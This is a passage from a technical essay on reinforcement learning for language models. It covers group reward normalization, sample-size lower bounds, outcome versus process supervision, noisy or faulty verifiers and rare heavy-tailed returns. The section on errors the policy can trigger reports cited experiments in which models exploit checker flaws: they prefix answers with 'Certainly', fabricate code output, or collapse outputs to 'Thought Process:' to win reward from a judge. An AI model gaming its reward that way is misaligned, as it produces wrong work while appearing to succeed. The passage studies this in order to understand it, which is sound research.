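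When the Brier score was the reward, the loss was 0.763 with the division and 0.673 without it. Roughly half of that gap came from unusable answers, which received the worst possible score. The run with the division produced 121 of them in 3,188 forecasts, and the other run produced 3. Among the questions that both runs answered properly, the forecasts were still significantly worse with the division, but the difference in accuracy was not significant. The theory also applies only loosely to this system, because it assumes that all rollouts in a group have the same evidence, and each of these agents did its own search.

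### When every rollout has its own result

The same division does far less harm in math training, where it changes only the weight of each prompt. Each rollout succeeds or fails separately, so in a large group lucky and unlucky rollouts have nearly the same divisor. Davis and Recht (2025) point out in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that the best policy therefore stays the same with a single prompt, and also with many prompts if the model is flexible enough to solve them all. They compare choosing between GRPO and REINFORCE to choosing between two standard loss functions for classification, neither of which is best for every task.

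Small experiments support this. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) found nearly identical accuracy with and without the division when each answer earned a reward of 0 or 1. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a 1-billion-parameter model reached 52.6% on grade-school math with standard GRPO. Two runs without either the division or a similar adjustment for response length reached 52.9% and 54.4%, a difference no larger than the variation between runs.

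Having a separate outcome for each attempt matters more than having a reward of 0 or 1. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trains agents to state the probability that their own attempt will succeed and scores that probability with a proper scoring rule. Because every attempt has its own outcome, the scores for a confident hit and a confident miss in a large group are divided by the same standard deviation, and reporting its true estimate remains the agent's best strategy. Some distortion should persist in small groups, where a single confident miss raises the standard deviation and so reduces its own penalty.

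Removing the division can also make a model worse when the reward combines several goals. *GDPO* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for the correct format. With the division, 76% of outputs had the correct format, averaged over five runs. Without it, none did, though accuracy was about the same.

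## How many outcomes are needed to tell good choices from bad

Many of the difficulties described so far come from particular algorithms and can be avoided with better ones. But when outcomes are random, every algorithm needs some minimum number of them to tell good choices from bad. The proof compares two worlds in which different actions are best and calculates how many outcomes it takes before the data from the two worlds look different. With fewer outcomes, any learner that usually chooses correctly in one world must often choose wrongly in the other.

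### Two worlds that look alike

In world A, option 1 succeeds 60% of the time and option 2 succeeds 50% of the time. In world B, the rates are swapped. The learner isn't told which world it is in, and it must pick the better option with an error probability $\delta$ of at most 5% in either world.

A single trial provides very little evidence. A success with option 1 is 1.2 times as likely in world A as in world B, while a failure is 1.25 times as likely in world B as in world A. The logarithm of such a ratio measures the evidence from one trial, and the logarithms of independent trials add up. In world A, an average trial of option 1 yields

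$$0.6 \ln 1.2 - 0.4 \ln 1.25 \approx 0.020$$

in favour of world A, because the successes barely outweigh the failures. Option 2 yields about the same.

The data are the learner's only information about which world it is in. To be right often enough, it has to pick option 1 at least 95% of the time in world A and at most 5% in world B. This requires average evidence of at least $(0.95 - 0.05)\ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.65$, which takes about 130 trials.

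Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier (2014), in *On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models*, prove an inequality that gives this result for any number of options, any way of choosing what to try next and any rule for when to stop:

$$\sum_a \mathbb{E}[N_a]\,\mathrm{KL}_a \;\ge\; (1-2\delta)\,\ln\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}.$$

Here $\mathbb{E}[N_a]$ is the average number of trials of option $a$ in world A, and $\mathrm{KL}_a$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average evidence from one of those trials.

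A real learner doesn't know that the success rates are 60% and 50%, so it also has to choose correctly in worlds where the rates are closer. In world C, option 1 succeeds slightly less than 55% of the time and option 2 slightly more. Each option's rate now differs from its rate in world A by 5 percentage points instead of 10. Evidence per trial grows with the square of this difference, so it falls to a quarter, and the minimum rises to about 520 trials.

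For normally distributed rewards with variance $\sigma^2$ and a gap $\Delta$ between the two means, the same comparison gives evidence of $(\Delta/2)^2/(2\sigma^2)$ per trial. The total number of trials $N$ must therefore average at least

$$\mathbb{E}[N] \;\ge\; \frac{8\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}\,(1-2\delta)\ln\frac{1-\delta}{\delta} \;\approx\; \frac{8\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}\,\ln\frac1\delta,$$

where the approximation holds for small $\delta$. As Kaufmann and colleagues point out, a stopping rule from 1970 reaches this limit as $\delta$ approaches zero, so the bound isn't just a product of a pessimistic proof.

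In the formula, the number of trials needed depends much more on the size of the gap than on the error probability. Cutting the error probability from 5% to 0.1% takes 2.6 times as many trials, while detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many. The number of trials is also proportional to the variance of the reward, which is at most 0.25 when the reward is 0 or 1 but can be far larger with rare large payoffs.

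### From the bound to a number of trials

People who compare two medical treatments or two versions of a web page usually fix the number of trials in advance. A standard test has a 5% chance of reporting a difference that doesn't exist and an 80% chance, called its power, of detecting a real difference of a chosen size. For success rates of 60% and 50%, the number of trials it needs for each option is

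$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \cdot \frac{0.6 \times 0.4 + 0.5 \times 0.5}{0.1^2} \approx 385.$$

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to a 5% false-positive rate in a two-sided test and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. If the success rates are 55% and 50%, the test needs about 1,560 trials of each option.

The test needs more trials than the lower bounds above because its task is different. The table compares four tasks for the 10-point gap.

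| Task | Trials in total |
|---|---|
| Know both success rates and find out which option has which, with 5% error | at least 130 on average |
| Try each option equally often, for a number of trials chosen to suit this gap, and pick the one with more successes, with 5% error | about 265 |
| Decide when to stop without knowing the rates, with at most 5% error whatever they are | at least 520 on average |
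| Pass the standard test, with 5% error and 80% power | 770 |

Halving the gap roughly quadruples all four numbers. A learner that only has to choose between the options needs fewer than 770 trials, because after 770 the option with more successes is the wrong one in only about 1 in 400 cases. But 98 episodes, the point at which an average policy-gradient step equals one standard error, are far too few for a reliable choice.

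The number of trials needed grows with the number of options. Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2004), in *The Sample Complexity of Exploration in the Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, study a learner that must find an option whose mean reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best, with error probability $\delta$. An earlier algorithm needed on the order of $(n/\varepsilon^2)\ln(1/\delta)$ trials for $n$ options. Mannor and Tsitsiklis prove that no way of choosing the trials can improve on that order. The factor $n$ appears because any option could be the best, and only trials of that option can show whether it is. If the learner knows the success rates but not which option has which rate, the order falls to $(n + \ln(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$.

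The tolerance $\varepsilon$ also limits the harm from having too few outcomes. When the difference between two choices is too small to detect, picking the worse one loses little per decision, although the losses can add up over many decisions.

The number of outcomes needed also depends on how the learner divides its trials among the options. *Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence* (2016) gives a tight lower bound on the number of trials needed to identify the best of several options at a given confidence, and an algorithm that estimates the best share of trials for each option and follows it. A reinforcement learner instead shifts its trials towards whatever has worked so far, so it tries poor options less often but takes longer to correct an early mistake.

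### Many situations with one outcome each

Training rarely provides hundreds of attempts at each option in the same situation. If a prompt gets eight rollouts, four with each option, the sound option has more successes 48% of the time, the poor one has more 26% of the time, and they tie the rest of the time.

If experience in one situation doesn't help with any other, each situation requires the full number of trials. Passing the standard test in 1,000 such situations would take 770,000 trials, and a single outcome in each would be almost useless for telling good choices from bad.

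One outcome per situation can be enough if a common rule governs the situations. Suppose the sound option succeeds 60% of the time and the poor one 50% of the time in all 1,000 situations, and the learner tries one of them at random in each. With about 500 outcomes for each option, the probability that the sound option has the higher observed success rate is above 99.9%. The learner never tries both options in the same situation, but it can use all 1,000 outcomes to learn the rule.

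Pooling the data barely helps with exceptions to the rule. Suppose the success rates are reversed in 100 of the 1,000 situations. The pooled data still favour the usual choice, now by an average of 8 percentage points, so the learner applies it everywhere and chooses wrongly in all 100 exceptions. A single outcome hardly helps to find them, because one failure of the usual choice raises the probability that the situation is an exception only from 10% to 12%.

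If the exceptions share a visible feature, such as being programming tasks in the same unusual language, the learner can apply a separate rule to them. But there are only 100 of these situations, which give about 50 outcomes for each option, and picking the option with the higher success rate would still be wrong about one time in six.

Pooling therefore depends on which situations the learner treats as alike. When a learner chooses among $M$ candidate rules, each bad rule could look good by luck. Keeping the total error probability at $\delta$ requires an error probability of about $\delta/M$ for each rule, so $\ln(1/\delta)$ becomes $\ln(M/\delta)$ in the estimate of how many samples are enough. With $\delta$ = 5%, choosing among a million rules takes only 5.6 times as many samples as making one comparison. But a learner that can choose separately between two options in each of 1,000 situations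 has $2^{1000}$ possible rules. The natural logarithm of that number is about 693, so the number of samples required again grows in proportion to the number of situations.

The reduction in outcomes needed depends on a good rule being among the candidates and on the situations where it is used resembling those in training. It also depends on the outcomes being independent, since 1,000 investments that all depend on the same market crash provide far fewer than 1,000 independent samples. With a neural network, nobody lists the candidate rules. The network may apply one rule to many prompts or memorize individual ones, and its success rate on the training prompts doesn't show which. A test on new prompts measures how well the rule carries over on average, but it can miss rare exceptions.

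### One number for a long episode

Researchers call feedback on each step *process supervision* and a single score at the end *outcome supervision*. Individual steps are harder to judge from a final score because each one usually accounts for only a small part of the result.

Suppose an episode has ten decisions, each with a step success rate of 60% after a good choice and 50% after a poor one, and the probability of final success is the average of the ten rates. If the learner receives a separate success or failure for each step, it needs 385 trials of each option to tell them apart. If it receives only the final result, a good choice raises the success probability by 1 percentage point instead of 10, and the same test needs about 39,000 episodes with each option. The same episodes can be used to test all ten decisions if the policy varies the decisions independently, but the number needed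 is still about 100 times higher.

In *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Ren and Xie (2026) prove a lower bound on the number of episodes needed in offline learning, where the learner has a fixed set of recorded episodes and can't try anything new. Each of an episode's $H$ steps earns a hidden reward between 0 and 1, and the episode's label is a number between 0 and $H$ whose average is the sum of those rewards. Reducing the expected loss to $\varepsilon$ can then require on the order of $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ episodes.

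The formula for two options gives the same order. The variance of the label can be as large as about $H^2$, and a loss of $\varepsilon$ spread over $H$ steps leaves a gap of only $\varepsilon/H$ at each, so the ratio $\sigma^2/\Delta^2$ is about $H^4/\varepsilon^2$. The hard case that Ren and Xie construct has one situation per step, two actions and deterministic transitions, so the difficulty comes entirely from compressing many rewards into one label. With process supervision, the corresponding lower bound over all tasks is $H^3/\varepsilon^2$, so Ren and Xie conclude that outcome supervision increases the number of samples needed by a factor of $H$.

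### Why the price can stay moderate

A factor of $H$ may seem surprisingly small, because a learner that sees only each episode's total can give one step too much credit and another too little, with the errors cancelling in every recorded episode. A new policy that combines the steps differently could then do much worse than predicted.

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) shows that recurring situations limit this problem. Suppose two histories lead to the same situation, and each can continue in either of two ways. If the estimated totals are correct for all four combinations, both histories must have the same error, and both continuations must have the opposite error. The errors therefore cancel for any policy that passes through this situation. The proof extends this idea to small errors and random transitions.

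The method first trains a model to estimate step rewards whose sums match the recorded totals as closely as possible. An ordinary offline algorithm then uses those estimates in place of the missing rewards. The analysis assumes that each recorded total is the exact sum of fixed step rewards and that the true reward function is among the candidates.

The number of episodes needed depends on *coverage*, the largest ratio between how often the new policy takes an action in a situation and how often that situation-action pair appears in the data. Suppose each step has one possible situation and the data come from a policy that picks one of two actions at random. For a new policy that always picks the same action, the ratio is 2. The same ratio for whole episodes of $H$ steps is $2^H$, or about a million for 20 steps. Jia and colleagues prove that coverage of individual situation-action pairs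 is enough, which makes outcome supervision no harder than process supervision, apart from factors polynomial in $H$. They conclude that any larger gap in practice probably comes from the algorithms.

When the learner collects its own data, wrong credit can also prevent it from finding out that it is wrong. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with two steps, in which only the second action matters. It has two possible explanations:

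| Explanation | First step | Second step, action 1 | Second step, action 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| False rewards | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

As long as the learner has tried only action 2, both explanations predict the observed total of 0.39. A learner that fits the rewards first may settle on the false explanation, which predicts a total of 0.38 for action 1. In that case, it never tries action 1 and never observes the true total of 0.40.

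Chen and colleagues avoid this by fitting the rewards and values together and preferring, among the explanations that fit, the one with the highest possible return. In the example, this leads the learner to try action 1. With returns scaled to between 0 and 1, their algorithm needs on the order of $C H^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, multiplied by a term for the complexity of the candidate models. The number of situations doesn't appear in this bound, so the result also applies when there are infinitely many. If no candidate model is exactly right, however, some error can remain no matter how much data the learner collects.

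The factor $C$ is the task's *coverability*, the coverage that the best possible data distribution could provide for every policy the learner might use. For a single choice among $K$ options, $C$ equals $K$. When coverability is small, Chen and colleagues find that outcome supervision needs at most about $H$ times as many episodes as a comparable algorithm with process supervision.

### When the price becomes exponential

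The same paper contains a task in which outcome supervision is exponentially harder, even though it has only two steps. The first action is a choice among a large set of directions in $d$-dimensional space, and one of them, $v$, is the hidden target. The reward for the first step increases with the similarity between the chosen direction $a$ and the target, with a small bonus if they are identical. The reward for the second step decreases with that similarity by the same amount. The expected total is therefore

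$$\tfrac23 + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{3}\,\mathbf{1}\{a = v\},$$

where $\varepsilon$ sets the size of the bonus and $\mathbf{1}\{a = v\}$ is 1 if the learner chose the target and 0 otherwise. With process supervision, every attempt provides information about how close the learner is, and the number of episodes needed grows only as $d^2$. With outcome supervision, every wrong direction has the same expected result, so the learner has to search for the target by trial and error. With the settings in the proof, the number of directions can grow as $1.5^{d/2}$, which is about 25,000 for 50 dimensions and more than 600 million for 100.

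This doesn't contradict the positive result, because the coverability of this task equals the number of directions. Process supervision avoids the search by using the regular relationship between direction and step reward. That relationship cancels when the step rewards are added up, so all the wrong directions look the same to a learner with only outcomes, and it can't pool its experience across directions.

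Progress can also be hard to detect when the outcome isn't a sum of step scores. Ren and Xie consider episodes that succeed only if every step succeeds. Suppose each of 20 steps has two possible actions and only one is right. A random attempt succeeds about once in a million tries, and a failure doesn't show whether the learner made one mistake or ten. If each step were scored separately, a single attempt would reveal all 20 correct actions. Ren and Xie prove that, for episodes of $H$ steps, reducing the expected loss below 1/8 can require at least $2^{H-2}$ recorded episodes, or about 262,000 for 20 steps. In their construction, the transitions are deterministic and the coverage of individual actions is at most 2.

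The polynomial results therefore require both good coverage of individual actions and a final score that preserves enough information about the steps. A sum does this when different histories lead to the same situations, but a product of successes and failures doesn't, because one failure makes the other steps irrelevant to the result.

Language models often lack these favourable conditions. Each new token becomes part of the situation, so once two texts differ, they never lead to the same situation again. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that coverage of individual actions is then essentially coverage of whole responses. A proof that fails because of one wrong step is also more like the all-or-nothing task than a sum.

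Training can still work because a pretrained model doesn't choose its tokens uniformly at random. Suppose the checker is deterministic and the model solves a prompt with probability $p$. A policy that produced only the model's correct responses, in their original proportions, would always succeed, and each of those responses would be $1/p$ times as likely as before. The data therefore cover at least one perfect policy with a ratio of $1/p$, however long the responses are. If the model solves the prompt 1% of the time, this ratio is 100. If it succeeds once in a million attempts, outcome supervision on that prompt alone is practically hopeless, and the model has to learn the missing steps from easier prompts or other feedback.

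### What a baseline can change

A baseline can stop an algorithm from wasting evidence. With 49 trials of each option, the observed difference in success rates has a standard error of 10 percentage points, as large as the true gap. A policy-gradient learner with the true value as its baseline needs the same total of 98 episodes, so it gets as much information from its outcomes as a direct comparison does.

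REINFORCE without a baseline can waste most of the evidence. If every reward in the two-option example increases by 10, a success earns 11 and a failure earns 10, but the two worlds are as easy to tell apart as before. Without a baseline, REINFORCE now needs about 45,000 episodes for its average step to equal one standard error. Subtracting the new expected reward, 10.55, brings this back to 98.

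A baseline can help only so much with this comparison, because it doesn't change the gap between the options, the randomness of the results or the number of independent outcomes. The lower bound applies to every procedure that turns the data into a choice, whatever baseline, critic or group normalization it uses. A poor baseline can make the learner need far more outcomes than the bound requires, but even the best one can't reduce the number needed below the bound.

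Reducing the number of outcomes needed requires different data. Scores for individual steps can widen the gap between good and bad choices relative to the noise, and information that explains part of a result can reduce the noise. More rollouts help only if they produce new outcomes, and repeated forecasts of the same event all share one outcome.

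## Reward errors that average out and errors that are learned

The calculations so far assumed that the score matches the result, but real checkers make mistakes. Software tests may accept a faulty program, and a math checker may reject "0.5" because its answer key has "1/2". The effect on training depends largely on whether the errors change between visits to a prompt. *Redrawn noise* is a new random error at each visit, so it averages out like other luck. *Fixed noise*, such as a wrong answer in the key, is the same at every visit, so repeating the prompt can't reveal it.

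### Why redrawn errors keep the direction

Suppose a checker accepts a wrong response with probability $f$ (the false-positive rate) and rejects a correct one with probability $n$ (the false-negative rate). If $r^*$ is the true reward and $r$ the observed one, then

$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid r^*] = f + (1-f-n)\,r^*.$$

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, build their analysis on this equation. Putting it into the policy gradient gives

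$$\mathbb{E}[r\,\nabla\ln\pi] = f\,\mathbb{E}[\nabla\ln\pi] + (1-f-n)\,\mathbb{E}[r^*\,\nabla\ln\pi] = J\,\nabla p, \qquad J = 1-f-n,$$

where $p$ is the probability of a correct response. The term with $f$ vanishes for the same reason that a constant baseline does. Errors therefore shorten the average step without turning it, as long as $J$ is positive. At $J = 0$ the average step is zero, and below that it points away from correct responses.

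With shorter steps, the learner needs more samples. When $f = n = 0.2$, true success rates of 60% and 50% appear as 56% and 50%. The learner now needs 276 episodes for its average step to equal one standard error, up from 98. That is 2.8 times as many, which matches $1/J^2$.

The factor $1/J^2$ is accurate when the errors hardly change the variance of the reward. More generally, the number of samples rises by roughly

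$$\frac{1}{J^2}\cdot\frac{q(1-q)}{p(1-p)}, \qquad q = f + Jp,$$

where $q$ is the share of responses that the checker accepts. On a prompt that the model solves 1% of the time, false negatives of 40% raise the requirement by a factor of 1.7. False positives of 40% give the same $J$ but raise it by a factor of 68, because they bury the few real successes.

The derivation requires that errors depend only on whether the response is correct. If the error rates differ between prompts, each prompt has its own $J$. As long as every $J$ is positive, this changes only how much weight each prompt gets. GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes those weights again.

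Noise can also lower the final accuracy when training penalizes moving away from the starting model. If the penalty is $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from that model, the best policy multiplies the starting odds of a correct response by $e^{J/\beta}$. With a strong penalty of $\beta = 0.25$ and a starting accuracy of 50%, the best policy is correct 98% of the time with a perfect checker ($J = 1$), 92% with $J = 0.6$ and 77% with $J = 0.3$. This may partly explain why *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Seddik and Lahlou, 2025) concludes that noisy rewards lead to a strictly worse policy. Its uncorrected runs lost between 0.2 and 30.7 points, according to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies. Those runs used such a penalty and no clipping, and a short test with clipping recovered about 6 points.

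### Errors that the policy can trigger

Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly and uses a certain word in 1% of its responses. The checker accepts every response with that word and judges all others correctly. Only 0.4% of the checker's verdicts are wrong, and $J$ is 0.99. But a response with the word always gets a reward of 1, while the others average 0.6, so the word has an advantage of almost 0.4. Training therefore makes the word more common, which raises the error rate, and more samples make this shift more certain.

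*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two language models on sums of decimal numbers. Moderate random errors mostly delayed learning. A checker that rejected correct answers in one common format also mostly delayed it, because the models learned to avoid that format. When the checker accepted anything that contained "Certainly", the model put the word at the start of mostly sound arithmetic. It soon earned nearly the maximum reward whether or not the sum was right, and learning stalled. When the word was "python", the model wrote code and made up the output. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% after training with a correct checker.

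A policy can exploit these errors even when they are not permanent features of a checker's code. Certain phrases also cause language models used as judges to score answers incorrectly, and Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which 94% of the policy's outputs turned into "Thought Process:".

### The same wrong label over many epochs

An *epoch* is one pass through the training data. If the answer key for a question contains a wrong answer $w$, the expected gradient on that question is $\nabla \pi(w)$, the direction that makes $w$ more probable. More rollouts give a more precise estimate of this direction, and more epochs move the model further along it. While the steps are small, 16 epochs multiply the wrong label's effect by 16. Errors that are redrawn each epoch partly cancel, so their typical effect grows only fourfold, while the useful signal grows 16-fold.

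The harm depends on how often the model produces $w$. If it never does, no group provides a training signal and the question is merely wasted. If $w$ is a mistake the model already tends to make, training reinforces it from the first epoch.

A recorded outcome that was partly luck has the same effect. On the first pass, the update is unbiased because the policy doesn't yet depend on that outcome. By the second pass the policy does depend on it, so the proof that the update is unbiased no longer applies.

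Suppose a policy trains for many epochs on 1,000 situations, each with one recorded result for the sound option and one for the poor option. If the policy can choose separately in each situation, it learns to pick whichever option succeeded in the record. This is the sound option in 30% of situations and the poor one in 20%. In the other 50%, both options had the same result, so the policy keeps choosing at random. Its success rate on the recorded outcomes rises from 55% to 80%, but on new attempts it is only 55.5%. A policy that has to use one rule everywhere learns to choose the sound option and succeeds 60% of the time on both the recorded outcomes and new attempts. Such a shared rule is probably why Bereket and Leskovec's models were still calibrated after 16 epochs on single outcomes.

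Training on new cases helps average out luck, because luck varies from case to case. It also helps average out labeling mistakes that are unrelated to anything in the questions, since these push shared parameters in different directions. But if the people or programs that write the labels keep making the same kind of mistake, new labels from the same source will repeat it, and only corrected labels help.

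### Three experiments with opposed titles

Three papers from 2026 seem to disagree about how much noise matters. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, argue that noise slows learning without changing where it ends, provided $J$ is positive. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, report small losses at moderate error rates. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, find large ones. They studied different kinds of error:

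| Study | Main model and task | What was wrong | New errors at each visit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rad and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B, Python programs | Rewards of single rollouts | Yes |
| Plesner and colleagues | Qwen3 8B, short Python programs | Test results of a whole group | Yes |
| Zhu and Kang | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, math | The answer key | No |

Rad and colleagues trained a model for two epochs, or 1,410 steps, with five runs per setting. The model solved 12.8% of the validation problems before training.

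| $J$ | False positives | False negatives | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The change of direction occurs where the theory predicts. Rad and colleagues acknowledge that training stopped too early to show whether the noisy runs would eventually catch up.

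The two rows with $J = 0.3$ also fit the theory, though not for the reason the paper gives. The paper cites the late stage of training, where the remaining error shrinks as $1/t^2$ without false negatives and as $1/t$ with them. That would favour the run with only false positives, but that run did worse. The early stage is more relevant at these accuracies. GRPO's average step is proportional to $J$ divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. At a success rate of 12.8%, the step is 2.3 times as large with only false negatives as with only false positives. Once the model solves more than half the problems, the step is larger with only false positives.

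The last row fits the theory less well. Under the theory, the speed of learning is proportional to $J$, yet a $J$ of −0.1 led to a loss of 12.6 points, while a $J$ of 1 led to a gain of only 8. Rad and colleagues suggest that responses grew too long during the decline and were cut off, which added false negatives.

With probability $p$, Plesner and colleagues flipped every test result in a group of 16 rollouts. If every response in the group contains code, a flip reverses every advantage, so the average advantage is $(1-2p)$ times the correct one. They trained on 374 problems and scored the model on 90 others by the average share of tests passed, minus a penalty for responses without a code block. Averaged over two late checkpoints, the score was 0.890 without noise, 0.884 with 10% flips, 0.870 with 30% and 0.806 with 40%. With 50% it was 0.355, below the untrained model's 0.487, and it varied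 greatly between runs.

Flipping whole groups is also a mild form of noise. With 10% errors, flipping individual rollouts gave lower scores, though each setting was run only once or twice. One likely reason is that when all the results in a group of 16 correct programs flip together, their rewards stay equal and the algorithm learns nothing from the group. Independent flips leave at least one wrong reward in 81% of such groups, and the algorithm then learns from differences caused entirely by error.

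A further experiment used separate random decisions for false positives and false negatives, in a grid of 25 combinations. The peak score was 0.892 with 5% of each and 0.781 with 50% of each, where $J = 0$. Although 0.781 is far above 0.487, it doesn't show that a model can learn to write better programs from random rewards. The penalty of 0.25 for a missing code block was never subject to noise, and the untrained model often used up its tokens before finishing an answer, so it could gain a lot just by learning to produce a complete program. The score of 0.781 also comes from the best checkpoint in runs with a single random seed.

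The grid can't show whether false positives or false negatives are worse, either. If exactly one of the two decisions is an error, all responses with code get the same reward, so the reward no longer ranks them. If both are errors, the ranking reverses. Swapping the two error rates therefore leaves the training signal essentially unchanged. The paper doesn't claim a general tolerance threshold or robustness to persistent errors. When a small language model replaced the tests as judge, the score peaked at 0.704 and then fell while the judge's ratings rose.

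Zhu and Kang started from a data set whose wrong labels were meant to be a model's own incorrect answers. They removed 16.4% of the examples, mostly because the labels were actually correct. These mislabeled examples had made earlier results look too robust. They then trained for three epochs on 12,769 problems with wrong labels only. Accuracy on MATH-500, a test of 500 competition problems, was 9 points lower than after training on correct labels, and about the same as when the reward checked only the format of the answer. The average training reward was 149% higher than with correct labels, because the model already tended to give those wrong answers.

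The error rates in the three papers aren't comparable. With half the labels wrong, Zhu and Kang's models ended 3.1% to 7.3% behind clean training, while a 50% flip rate prevented learning in Plesner and colleagues' runs. A flip rewards the wrong responses and penalizes the correct ones, so at a rate of 50% the flipped groups cancel out the unflipped ones on average. A wrong label rewards a particular wrong answer, but the correctly labelled half of the data still rewards correct answers. The wrong labels therefore do less damage, though repetition doesn't remove it.

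### What a correction formula can repair

If the error rates are known, a formula can undo them on average. Wang, Liu and Li (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, introduced such a correction for reinforcement learning, and Cai and colleagues adapted it to language models. Their backward correction replaces the observed reward with

$$\hat r = \frac{r - f}{1-f-n},$$

whose average is the true reward. With 10% false positives and 20% false negatives, which they used in a synthetic test, an accepted response gets 1.29 and a rejected one −0.14. Their forward correction needs only $n$ and multiplies the gradient by $n$ for accepted responses and by $n - 1$ for rejected ones.

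Neither correction changes the direction of the average step, which is already correct when errors are redrawn, and neither reduces the number of samples needed by undoing the errors. The forward weights equal $r - (1-n)$, which is the noisy reward with a constant baseline. The backward correction subtracts the constant $f$ and multiplies the step by $1/J$, which increases signal and noise equally. The backward correction does restore the balance between the reward and a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

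Cai and colleagues point out that GRPO's normalization would cancel the backward correction, so they apply both corrections after normalization. They report results close to those from training with correct rewards. The corrected runs also differ from ordinary GRPO in baseline and step size, and those changes may account for much of the gain.

The formulas don't describe the error in fixed wrong labels. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) notes that wrong answers here form an open set, whereas methods for estimating label errors usually assume fixed categories. A single error rate also doesn't identify which questions have wrong labels. Zhu and Kang gave the forward correction the true error rate and tested it and four other improved algorithms on data with 50% wrong labels. None of the five beat plain GRPO by more than 2% on every benchmark.

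Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from a data set for translating questions into database queries and found errors in 372. Across five models, training on the corrected examples gave 5.7% to 12.1% higher accuracy than training on the originals.

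## Returns dominated by rare large gains or losses

Even an accurate score can mislead a learner if much of an option's expected return comes from rare results. Suppose an option pays 1 with probability 0.999 and loses 2,000 with probability 0.001. Its mean payoff is 0.999 − 2 = −1.001, so declining it for a payoff of 0 is better. But a learner that tries the option 500 times has a $0.999^{500}$, or 61%, chance of never seeing a loss.

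In a run without a loss, REINFORCE without a baseline moves the policy towards the option after every try, and declining changes nothing. Every update that has an effect therefore favours the wrong choice. Using the average of these results as a baseline doesn't help, because the average lies between 0 and 1 and declining scores below it.

| Losses in 500 tries | Probability | Average payoff observed |
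|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.6% | +1.00 |
| 1 | 30.3% | −3.00 |
| 2 | 7.6% | −7.00 |
| 3 or more | 1.4% | −11.01 or lower |

The average return from a run is an unbiased estimate, so its expected value is the true mean, −1.001. But no run gives an estimate near −1. Most runs give a positive average, and the rest overstate the loss at least threefold. The standard error falls to the size of the mean only after about 4,000 tries, and even after 10,000 tries the average is still positive in 3% of runs.

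The timing of a loss also matters, because REINFORCE takes smaller steps for actions that already have a high probability. With a step size of 1 and an update after every episode, a learner that starts at 50/50 and has no loss in 500 episodes ends up choosing the option about 99.8% of the time. A loss of 2,000 then lowers that rate only to about 89%. The same loss in the first episode would have lowered it to almost zero.

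This learner keeps trying the option, so it will have more losses to learn from. Rare gains are harder to discover. If all the signs are reversed, the option usually returns −1, occasionally returns +2,000, and has a mean of +1.001. Each ordinary result now makes the learner less likely to try the option again. Unless a gain comes early, the learner will try the option only about 15 times in a million episodes, which gives it a 1.5% chance of finding the gain.

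In *Policy Search with Rare Significant Events*, Ecoffet and André (2021) studied a similar problem, in which an agent looks for a partner but most candidates refuse to cooperate whatever it offers. They found that policy gradient methods struggled as useful events became rarer, while an evolution strategy, which searches directly among whole policies, was unaffected.

### Heavy tails

The option above has a large but finite variance, so its average eventually settles down. With a *heavy-tailed* distribution, extreme values become less likely more slowly than exponentially, and the variance can be infinite. A standard example is the Pareto distribution, for which

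$$P(X > x) = x^{-a} \quad\text{for } x \ge 1.$$

Its moment of order $m$, $\mathbb{E}|X|^m$, is finite only if $m < a$. With $a = 1.4$, the mean is 3.5 and the variance is infinite.

Bubeck, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2012), in *Bandits with heavy tail*, worked out how many tries a learner needs when only moments up to order $1+\varepsilon$ are finite, with $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1. If an option's mean is $\Delta$ below the best, their algorithm tries it on the order of

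$$\left(\frac{1}{\Delta}\right)^{(1+\varepsilon)/\varepsilon} \ln n$$

times in $n$ rounds. With finite variance ($\varepsilon = 1$), this is $1/\Delta^2$ apart from the logarithm, the same order as for bounded rewards. It rises to $1/\Delta^3$ for $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and to $1/\Delta^5$ for $\varepsilon = 0.25$.

Bubeck and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can improve on this order, using two options that differ only in how often they give a rare reward. For $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and a gap of 0.1, both options give either 25 or nothing, and the probability of getting 25 is 0.8% for one and 0.4% for the other. The standard test from the section on sample size would need about 5,800 trials of each option, compared with 385 for success rates of 60% and 50%, which have the same gap. For a gap of 0.05, the rare reward is 100, with probabilities of 0.1% and 0.05%, and the test would need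 about 47,000 trials of each option.

### Truncated means and medians of means

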